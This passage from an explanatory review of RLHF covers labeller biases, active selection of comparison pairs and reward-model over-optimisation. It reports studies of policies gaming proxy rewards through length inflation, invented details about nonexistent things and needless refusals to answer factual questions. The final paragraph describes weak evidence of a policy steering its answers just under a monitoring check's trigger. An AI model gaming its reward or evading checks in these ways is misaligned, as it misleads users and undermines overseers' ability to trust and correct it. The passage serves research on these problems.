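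Labellers' own explanations suggest that surface features have little effect on their choices. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort the reasons labellers wrote for their choices. About 90% mentioned qualities close to those NVIDIA had asked about, such as helpfulness and correctness. Only 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned factors related to sycophancy. NVIDIA had told labellers to focus on substance, and they may have done so, but people don't always know what influenced their choices.

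Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a method from psychology to test whether people notice when their choice between two AI answers is swapped. Fifty people chose between pairs of answers and explained their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice in 91% of the 200 cases. One praised the "specific and accurate information" in an answer they had just rejected.

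The original choices were not necessarily arbitrary. Participants couldn't see the two answers side by side when they wrote their explanations, and some explanations still fitted the answer they had originally chosen. But the finding makes written reasons weak evidence of why someone preferred an answer. Wu's participants matched the existing labels in Anthropic's public data only 56.1% of the time, not much better than chance.

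### Stress and distressing material

Labellers' working conditions could affect their choices as well. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that immediately validate a user's feelings and defer practical advice. If many labellers work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and the reward model would learn the shift.

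The paper offers a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but reports no data. Its most direct prediction is that the more distressing material labellers see, the more they prefer emotionally validating answers. Outsiders can't test this without companies' records. The pilot would compare three versions of a small Tülu 3 model, from successive stages of training, on 200 prompts to test whether an emotionally validating style appears mainly in replies to distressed users.

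A positive result wouldn't show that stressed labellers caused the style, because GPT-4o, not people, judged the newly generated comparisons used for Tülu 3's preference training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the pilot would test only their measurements. They also acknowledge that most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, like the work in Kenya, and much less from comparing answers. Nobody has yet shown that labellers' mood affects preference data, though it plausibly could, since mood affects other judgements.

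### Country and background

PRISM's original 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, but the sample leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people. *PLURAL* (2026) counts only nine respondents from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil. About 99% of PRISM's comparisons are in English. The dataset is useful for studying differences between individuals, but it can't show what people in most of those countries want.

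Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to train one model on everyone's pooled preferences and another that adapted to each participant. When participants chose among opening replies from four models, they picked the personalised model's 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5%. The gap may be small because people mostly want the same things from a chatbot, or because the answers they had originally rated were too alike to reveal differences in what they want.

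*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the latter explanation. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests. Three expressed different values. For example, one reply to someone grieving might draw on their faith, and another might just tell them that healing takes time. The fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

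In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced answers, but many people leaned clearly towards one side or the other, which national averages would hide. The English answers of 21 language models were much more alike. They leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers drew four answers from one model, the set included an answer reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time on average, so labellers shown such a set would usually have no traditional answer to choose.

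The researchers chose answers for the survey that differed in values, and their main analysis left out cases where people picked the ordinary answer. So the survey shows that people's preferences can differ widely, but not how often those preferences depend on values in daily use.

The same team released a successor to PRISM called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which helps researchers tell whether a disagreement reflects a divided population or one careless labeller.

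### What averaging can and cannot remove

Averages over a large dataset can be very repeatable and still contain a bias that most labellers share, although a common reply to these problems is that they average out. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), researchers had people compare ways of placing adverts in chatbots' answers, then repeatedly split the judgements into random halves. The results from the two halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1, but any bias that most labellers shared would be in both halves.

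Suppose 60% of careful labellers would choose answer A, which is accurate, over answer B, which is wrong but sounds more confident, and that one labeller in five isn't careful. If the careless labellers choose at random, A's expected share falls to 58% (four fifths of 60%, plus one fifth of 50%). If they all choose B, it falls to 48%. The table shows how often A would win a majority vote.

| Number of labellers | One in five chooses at random | One in five chooses the confident answer |
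|---|---|---|
| 11 | 71% | 45% |
| 101 | 95% | 34% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

If labellers' errors are independent, collecting more judgements makes the right result almost certain. Random choices can move the better response's share of the votes towards 50% but not below it. A bias that labellers share can reverse the order, and collecting more judgements then makes the wrong result almost certain.

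An experiment by Wu also suggests that the effect of labelling errors depends on which pairs are mislabelled. Wu trained small reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons after swapping some of the chosen and rejected answers. Swapping 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the clearest differences left much of the signal intact, but swapping the 30% with the smallest differences nearly destroyed it. Real labellers' errors probably fall mostly on close pairs too, since people are less consistent when their preference is slight.

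Shared conditions can also make a workforce less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 labellers working in groups of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent labellers if judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The correlation is an assumption, because nobody has measured it for RLHF.

The language models that judged answers for *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, more often than people did. But they may share mistakes, as contractors who consult the same chatbot would. To find a shared error, a developer has to change something the labellers have in common. For example, it could rewrite a confident answer in a plainer style, or give some labellers time to check the facts, and see whether the preferred answer changes.

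## Experiments on choosing which answers to compare

Labellers can only judge the answers a developer shows them, and some pairs improve a reward model much more than others. If two explanations of the Moon landing for a six-year-old use nearly the same words, a labeller's choice between them is close to random. If one explanation is gibberish, the labeller will reject it, but the reward model would have predicted that anyway. The most useful pairs differ in ways people care about, and the reward model can't yet predict which answer they will prefer. Exploration means generating and choosing answers so that labellers see more of these pairs.

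### Coverage, and when to collect comparisons

A developer who collects every comparison in advance can't explore, and the comparisons go stale as the policy's answers change.

Researchers describe this problem in terms of coverage, which is how well the answers in the comparisons represent those the best policy would write. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) measure coverage with a number C. C is the smallest number that, multiplied by the variation in the sampled answers, at least matches the variation in the best policy's answers in every respect, so a larger C means worse coverage. C can't exceed the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the sampling policy.

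For example, suppose the best policy would tell the Moon landing as a bedtime story half the time, but the starting model does so only 1% of the time. The ratio of these shares is 50. Only about 20 in every 1,000 pairs from the starting model include a story. If training raises the share of stories to 10%, about 190 in every 1,000 pairs include one, so labellers have far more chances to show that they like stories.

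Developers can collect comparisons on three schedules. In offline collection, all the answers come from the starting model. In periodic collection, developers gather new answers from the latest policy at intervals, as Anthropic and Meta did with their weekly batches. In online collection, they update the policy after every small batch, so the answers always come from a recent version.

Chen and colleagues recommend avoiding answers of uncertain quality in offline training, where the dataset is fixed and nobody can check whether they are good. In online training, they recommend trying such answers, since labellers will soon correct a mistake. These approaches are called pessimism and optimism, and in one method they describe, changing a single sign in the objective switches between them.

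Kim and colleagues calculate how much online collection could reduce the number of comparisons needed. To get within a small distance ε of the best policy, offline learning needs at least about C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. Online DPO needs about R²/ε² or C × ln(R/ε), whichever is larger, where R limits how far the best policy can be from the starting one. If C is 1,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, that is 100,000 comparisons offline and about 3,900 online, leaving out constants and smaller factors. Online DPO needs fewer comparisons even without a special method for choosing pairs, because each update improves the policy's coverage, which makes the next batch more informative.

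The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that each batch is large enough, and that a simple formula with fixed features describes the policy, which isn't true of a real language model. Kim and colleagues also ran experiments in which reward models supplied the labels. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate rose from 32% to 41% with offline DPO and to 45% with three rounds of online DPO. In a second test, on summarising, offline DPO stopped improving early while online DPO kept improving for five rounds. But the online run got new labels in every round, while the offline run made five passes over the first round's labels, so the test shows that fresh labels are better than repeated ones but doesn't show how the methods compare with equal numbers of labels.

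### Measuring what a comparison would teach

Researchers who collect comparisons online must still choose which of the policy's answers to compare. They usually train several reward models, called an ensemble, that all fit the existing comparisons but can score other answers differently. Where the models disagree, the existing comparisons don't determine which answer is better, so a new comparison would help.

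Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a standard formula to calculate the expected information from a comparison. Entropy measures uncertainty and is 1 bit for a 50–50 choice and 0 for a certain one. The formula takes the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of its members' individual predictions.

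| Pair | Predicted chance that the first answer wins | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical explanations | Every model predicts 50% | 0 bits |
| A good explanation and gibberish | Every model predicts 99% | 0 bits |
| A bedtime story and a plain account | Half predict 90%, half predict 10% | 0.53 bits |

The average prediction is 50% for both the identical explanations and the story, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. Every model predicts that people would be evenly split on the explanations, and asking people to compare them again wouldn't improve the predictions. For the story, each model makes a firm prediction, and half of the models must be wrong.

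Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had their best results with double Thompson sampling, which draws two reward models at random from an ensemble and compares the answer one scores highest with the answer the other scores highest. They reached high performance with far fewer queries, but they updated only the reward model, not the language model.

### Google DeepMind's simulated labellers

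*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same Google DeepMind team, extended this to training the policy as well. The team started from a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open model, that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. They took 200,000 training prompts from an internal Google collection covering subjects such as writing, coding and science, and set aside another 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test.

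The experiments used a reward model instead of people to choose between answers. It was built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The reward model scored both answers, used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into a probability of choosing each one, and then picked one at random according to those probabilities.

The team compared four methods:

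- Offline RLHF collected all its comparisons from the starting model, then trained the reward model and the policy.
- Periodic RLHF collected new answers from the latest policy every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, and each time retrained both models from their starting points on all the data so far.
- Online RLHF adjusted both models after every batch of 64 comparisons.
- Information-directed exploration did the same as online RLHF but also chose which answers to compare.

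In the two online methods, the policy wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. Online RLHF sent the simulator a random pair. Information-directed exploration sent the pair on which the predictions of an ensemble of 100 small networks varied most. The ensemble was attached to one language model and increased the reward model's size by well under 5%. Each member combined a trainable network with a fixed random one, which helps keep the members' predictions different where there is little data.

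One example prompt was a question about whether a comment on getting water from vegetables was positive or negative. The ensemble's least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and its most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

The policy also trained on pairs that the simulator never labeled. For each prompt, the method paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen answers and used the reward model's prediction as the training signal. It did something similar for 64 more prompts that had no labels. Much of the policy's training therefore used pairs with the clearest predicted difference, although the simulator labeled the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes.

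Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal. The ordinary signal for an answer is its predicted chance of winning minus one half. If an answer has a 70% chance of beating another, the signals are +0.2 for the first and −0.2 for the second. A nudge of 0.05 would change them to +0.25 and −0.15. The nudge may help because probability taken from a rejected answer can go to answers nobody has compared, as can happen with DPO. Stopping early or training more slowly also avoided the collapse, but produced worse policies.

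Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF with 200,000. Online RLHF and periodic RLHF also did much better than offline RLHF. The tenfold reduction in choices therefore comes from fresh answers, frequent updates and the nudge, as well as the choice of pairs. The team also tried updating the policy without a reward model, as DPO does, and got only modest gains over offline RLHF.

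The simulator makes these results harder to apply to people. Its choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the reward models are trained on the assumption that choices do. It has one fixed set of preferences, whereas people get tired, misread prompts and come from different cultures. It also judged the final test, so any quirk in its preferences would count as quality both in training and in the results. Asghari and colleagues argue that the findings will probably carry over because a simulator much larger than the policy makes sufficiently complex choices. That is a fair reason to expect some saving with people, but not necessarily a tenfold one. They also say that they don't give enough detail for others to reproduce the work.

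The paper's abstract also mentions a 1,000-fold gain, with 1 million labels expected to match 1 billion offline. The team extrapolated this figure by fitting a curve to each method's results, assuming that every tenfold increase in labels cuts the share of lost comparisons by a constant factor. For offline RLHF, the curve extends to 5,000 times the largest dataset they used, so small errors can change the estimate a lot. If the curve's exponent were 10% larger from 200,000 labels onwards, offline RLHF would need about 460 million labels instead of 1 billion, and the gain would be 460-fold. The team also assumed that the win rate keeps rising towards 100%, though either method could level off sooner.

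### Why the most uncertain pair can be the wrong one

A second large experiment used AI judges and found that choosing uncertain pairs could be worse than choosing at random. For *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt, estimated the quality of the answers with an ensemble, and used each of nine rules to pick one pair. A large language model scored the two answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average score won. The researchers then used each resulting dataset to train a chatbot with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

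The table gives the gain from seven of the rules, in points out of 100. The starting model scored 50.6 on average across four chatbot benchmarks and 29.0 on the reward-model benchmark. The researchers treat differences of at least 0.8 points in the first column and 2 points in the second as significant.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
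| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| The favourite of one sampled reward model and the least favourite of another (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 answers (MaxMin) | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| A large Qwen 3 model's answer over a small one's, with no judge (DeltaQwen) | +13.7 | +10.0 |

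Double Thompson sampling tends to find two good answers, which is useful for identifying the best one. But DPO trains directly on the pair, and two good answers give it little to learn from. DRTS and DeltaUCB are designed to pick a good answer and a much worse one. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better chatbot than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed more variety and took about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the full original dataset.

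InfoMax is similar to DeepMind's rule, but it did worse than random choice when Melikidze and colleagues used it to train a chatbot. This is probably because DeepMind trained its reward model on uncertain pairs and then used that model to choose clearer pairs for training the policy, while Melikidze and colleagues used DPO to train the chatbot directly on the uncertain pairs. For training reward models, InfoMax did about as well as random choice. A developer using DPO should therefore probably choose pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality, while one training a separate reward model has more reason to choose uncertain pairs.

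The highest chatbot score came from DeltaQwen, a rule that didn't use any judgements. It always treated the answer from a model with 32 billion parameters as better than the answer from one with 0.6 billion. Its advantage came mostly from one benchmark, and it did much worse with two alternatives to DPO. Still, the result suggests that much of what models learned through DPO on these prompts was how a strong model's answers differ from a weak one's, which wouldn't help much with questions of taste.

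DRTS and DeltaUCB need fewer labels, but they still take a lot of computing because they generate 30 answers to every prompt. The researchers suggest choosing which models to use before generating any answers in future work. They used an AI judge to compare many rules at scale, and they propose adding an interface for human labellers later.

### Rewarding unfamiliar answers

Choosing among sixteen answers doesn't help if they all resemble answers that have already been compared. An exploration bonus addresses this by training the policy to write more answers that differ from those.

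Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate the bonus from past comparisons. Their method, DEPO, first turns each answer into a list of 512 numbers taken from the language model's internal activity. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives a vector ψ that describes how the two differ. A matrix V keeps a running record of the differences that labellers have already judged. The bonus for a new pair is proportional to:

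√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

Suppose there is only one kind of difference between answers, ψ is always 1, and V starts at 1 and grows by 1 with each comparison. The square root is then 1 before any comparisons, 0.5 after three and 0.1 after 99. If labellers have judged 99 pairs that differ in technical detail and none that differ in whether they tell a story, the bonus for a story pair is ten times as large as the bonus for another pair that differs in technical detail. DEPO adds the bonus to the DPO objective, so the policy keeps trying stories until there is enough evidence about them. This could matter if early labellers happened to reject two bad stories, since ordinary training might then make stories too rare for anyone to judge a good one.

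DEPO has a mathematical guarantee, which assumes the Bradley–Terry model and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Its measured gains are small. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for three rounds with DEPO won 92.8% of comparisons with the starting model on a set of general prompts, against 91.2% with online DPO and 92.4% with the best earlier bonus. The model that judged these comparisons had also supplied the training labels. On the separate AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, the scores were 41.6 for DEPO, 36.1 for online DPO and 40.1 for the best earlier bonus. DEPO also helped on programming problems, where the better of two programs was the one that passed more tests. It solved 18.8% of the medium-difficulty problems, compared with 14.5% for online DPO.

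When Zhang and colleagues doubled the weight on the exploration bonus, the win rate on general prompts fell to 89.6%, below that of online DPO without any bonus.

### The case for choosing at random

The online policy may already write answers varied enough that a random pair is nearly as good as a chosen one. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh et al., 2026) tested this with online DPO on four models of up to about 7 billion parameters, using reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. The active method picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. It had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each cycle of choosing, labelling and updating took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

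Active selection did help when training was fragile. With Gemma-2B, some runs that used random selection collapsed, and scores on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge, though results varied enormously between runs. With active selection, the scores hardly changed. This could be valuable to a developer who can do only one run, but the benefit was much smaller for stronger models.

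Oh and colleagues tested only one way of choosing pairs, and it didn't use an ensemble, so their result doesn't contradict DeepMind's. It does seem to conflict with the success of DRTS and DeltaUCB, which also look for large gaps. The results may differ because Melikidze and colleagues drew on 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues took every answer from one policy, whose answers would have been more alike. How pairs are chosen may matter less when the answers are similar, and RLHF itself can reduce the variety of a model's answers.

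Uncertainty estimates can also be wrong. Disagreement within an ensemble is useful only if it reflects missing knowledge rather than noise in people's choices. Otherwise the method will keep selecting pairs on which people are split, and their labels will be hard to predict but teach the reward model nothing. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to estimate this uncertainty, found that the size of the reward model and the model it started from mattered most. It notes that most earlier studies adopted one method without testing it against others. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), which concerns labelling emotions in text, a rule based on disagreement between plausible models collapsed while random selection stayed stable. That task isn't RLHF, but it also requires distinguishing a model's lack of knowledge from differences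 of opinion among people.

Collecting the choices from people would also be slow. DeepMind's method updated its models after every 64 choices, so 20,000 choices took about 313 rounds. If a vendor delivered one round a week, that would take six years. A standing team that finished a round every hour would need 13 days of continuous work. This is possible, but it requires labellers in several time zones and software that never keeps them waiting. Larger batches would reduce the number of rounds, but many pairs in each batch would then address the same gap in the reward model's knowledge.

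The saving also depends on the price of a label. Suppose a specialist charges $5 per comparison and an AI judge costs one cent. Avoiding 180,000 comparisons would save $900,000 with the specialist but only $1,800 with the AI judge, which might not pay for the extra computing and engineering. Active selection therefore makes most sense for expensive human judgements, which these experiments on chatbots did not use.

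### The result to repeat with people

DeepMind's finding that fewer than 20,000 choices can match 200,000 is the one that most needs repeating with real labellers. A full repeat would be expensive because of the offline dataset. A cheaper first step would be to run online RLHF twice with 20,000 human choices each time, once with random pairs and once with pairs the ensemble chose. People who had supplied none of the training data would then compare the two chatbots without knowing which was which.

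This smaller test wouldn't confirm the tenfold saving, but it would show whether choosing pairs helps when people do the judging. The developer should also have several labellers judge a sample of pairs from each run. If they disagree much more often about the ensemble's pairs than about the random ones, the ensemble may be selecting pairs that people can't reliably judge either.

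## Experiments on optimising a learned reward too far

A reward model will make mistakes however carefully the developer chooses its comparisons, and a policy trained to get high scores will tend to write answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. The reward model will pick the better of two random answers 75% of the time, a respectable result. But an answer that scores 2 points above average will typically be only 1 point better than average, with the other point due to error. Testing the reward model on ordinary pairs of answers doesn't reveal this problem, because few pairs include the very high scores that training steers the policy towards.

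In this example a higher score still means a better answer on average, so optimisation is less useful than it looks but never harmful. True quality falls only if the errors get worse as scores rise. For instance, labellers might usually prefer the longer of two explanations of the Moon landing when neither is longer than 200 words. A reward model could learn from this that longer is always better, and give its top score to a 2,000-word explanation that is far too long for a six-year-old. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

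### The gold-reward experiments of 2022

Using people to measure over-optimisation is expensive, because they have to judge the policy's answers again and again as it changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores for the policies' answers.

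They did this with PPO and with best-of-N. Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimisation.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With N at 10, the proxy's top choice was "A sponge", the right answer. With N at 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) and a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). With N at 30,000, it was a claim about potholes, which the gold model mistakenly scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels, but not any gap between those labels and what people want.

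Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. These curves fitted the gain in gold score:

Best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b come from the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a reflects how fast quality improves at first, and b reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

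The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero, which is at d = a/(2b). The gain there is a²/(4b). For example, if a were 1 and b were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, with a gain of 1.

| N | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 10. By the same method, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to 60,000.

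Larger proxies and more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at about the same distance from their starting points.

### Later tests of the pattern

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models, which are long out of date, but later researchers have found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from DPO, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score.

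The 2022 experiments didn't produce a clear rule for how far to optimise with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-N with up to 8,192 answers. As they raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain grew slowly, roughly in proportion to √(ln M). If the proportion were exact, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only a quarter. A curve based on ln M fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but curves proportional to M or √M fitted far worse.

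Their theory also implies that the KL divergence should grow in line with ln M. For best-of-N, ten times as many comparisons therefore justify choosing from about ten times as many answers.

Quality sometimes stays close to its peak as optimisation continues. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies of similar size and measured quality with two 8-billion-parameter gold models. The proxy score rose steadily while the gold score levelled off, and by the end 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. But the gold score never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, and they attribute this to the KL penalty.

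The models' behaviour changed a lot even though the gold scores stayed flat. Wang and colleagues asked the models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. Before reinforcement learning, the two starting models made up details in 83% and 95% of cases. Policies trained against a reward model built on Qwen did so in 97% to 100%. Those trained against one built on Llama did so in 17% and 30%, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen one gave higher scores to confident detail, and the Llama one to signs of diligence.

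*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward climbed during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became 86 words longer on average and gained citations and legal jargon.

The outcome depends on which answers the reward model gets wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that overrating every answer equally does no harm. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated that errors among the best answers matter most. Moderate optimisation gave nearly ideal results even when the reward model ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly, but when it reversed the order of the top answers, results looked acceptable at first and then collapsed.

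### Longer answers

Researchers have studied reward models' preference for longer answers more than most of their other flaws, partly because length is easy to measure. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. They also ran PPO with no reward model, rewarding answers only for being close to a target length above the starting model's average.

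| Source of comparisons | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate over starting model | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging answers to general questions | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Votes on technical answers | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| AI-generated conversations | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. The OpenAI models that judged the answers may have favoured long ones, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on the general questions and 52% on the conversations. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it lengthened them with useful description instead.

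The longer answer won 56% to 63% of the comparisons, a slight preference for length, but the reward models had a stronger bias towards it. They learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions, including wrong ones, usually favoured the longer answer.

More recently, Wang and colleagues linked answer length to between 14% and 30% of the proxy gain that gold scores didn't match. The 2023 figures concern the whole gain in reward, so the two aren't directly comparable. In the run with the largest share, the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens.

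Simple methods of controlling length have often made answers worse. When Singhal and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward, training failed on two of the three datasets. Removing comparisons until longer answers had no advantage shortened answers to the technical questions to 148 tokens, and these beat ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time, but on the general questions it left the reward model barely better than chance. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty cut answers to 152 tokens but lowered the win rate against the starting model from 66.6% to 60.4%.

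A length penalty can also leave much of a reward model's bias toward longer answers in place. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tested a reward model with such a penalty and found that it chose correctly in 80% of pairs where the better answer was longer, but only 59% where the better answer was shorter.

A newer method, which rescales rewards to discourage unnecessary length, does much better. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training doubled the average length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With the new method, the average stayed at 1,178 while the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Unwanted length therefore seems largely fixable, although the reward model may have other flaws that are harder to measure.

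### Testing reward models in advance

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so developers want to know beforehand which reward model will produce the best policy. They usually test how often a reward model picks the better answer, but this has been an unreliable guide. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the benchmark RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

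*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of reward models, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. In five of its six parts, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one good answer out of four, so guessing would get 25%. These parts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following exact instructions, such as answering without the letter u. The sixth part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. The best model tested averaged 84% but scored only 66% on exact instructions.

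Malik and colleagues then checked whether these scores predicted results. For best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on other tests. The link was much weaker for PPO with 17 reward models. The worst reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 could produce equally good ones. This difference makes sense because best-of-N picks from an unchanged model's answers, while PPO can move the policy towards answers unlike any in the benchmark.

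Some reward models with high scores did badly in PPO because they came from a different line of models than the policy, or because they had been trained on different prompts. In one such mismatch, the reward model and the policy came from the same Llama base model but had different post-training, so shared pretraining may matter less than post-training. Wang and colleagues trained all their reward models on the same data and found that policies could not exploit a reward model from their own pretraining family more easily than one from another family.

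An AI judge's benchmark accuracy can mislead about how well a policy trained with it will perform. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two judges that had similar benchmark scores. The reward rose in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed on tests that included science, coding and following instructions.

Better tests of reward models may help somewhat. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives more weight to mistakes that would do more damage in training. This usually predicts the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy does, though the correlation can still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict the preferences of particular users, and reports that its scores are more closely linked to both best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. Developers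 still have to train a policy and examine its answers to find out how good a reward model is.

### What the remedies achieve

Wang and colleagues compared several remedies on the same Qwen policy. In some runs, they used the gold models to score a share of the policy's answers during training. For those answers, they replaced the proxy score with the gold score and subtracted a penalty if the proxy score was too far above the gold score. Two Gemma 4 models not used in training judged the results.

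| Change to training | Win rate over starting model |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Length penalty | 60.4% |
| The lower score from two reward models | 61.4% |
| Checks on 2% of answers, with large fines | 67.2% |
| Checks on 20% of answers, with small fines | 71.4% |
| Checks where the main reward model scored an answer well above a second one | 73.1% |

Taking the lower of two scores is a simple form of ensemble, and should help when one reward model overrates an answer and the other doesn't. Here the two reward models came from different families, but the policy still did worse than with no remedy, and its answers grew to 728 tokens. An ensemble can't correct an error that all its models share, and both of these probably favoured long answers.

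The checks worked better, but they used a lot of gold scores. Training involved about 307,000 answers, so checking 20% of them took about 61,000 gold scores, which would be costly if people provided them. Checking answers on which the reward models disagreed took fewer than half as many. There was weak evidence that the policy had started to write more answers for which the disagreement was just below the level that triggered a check.

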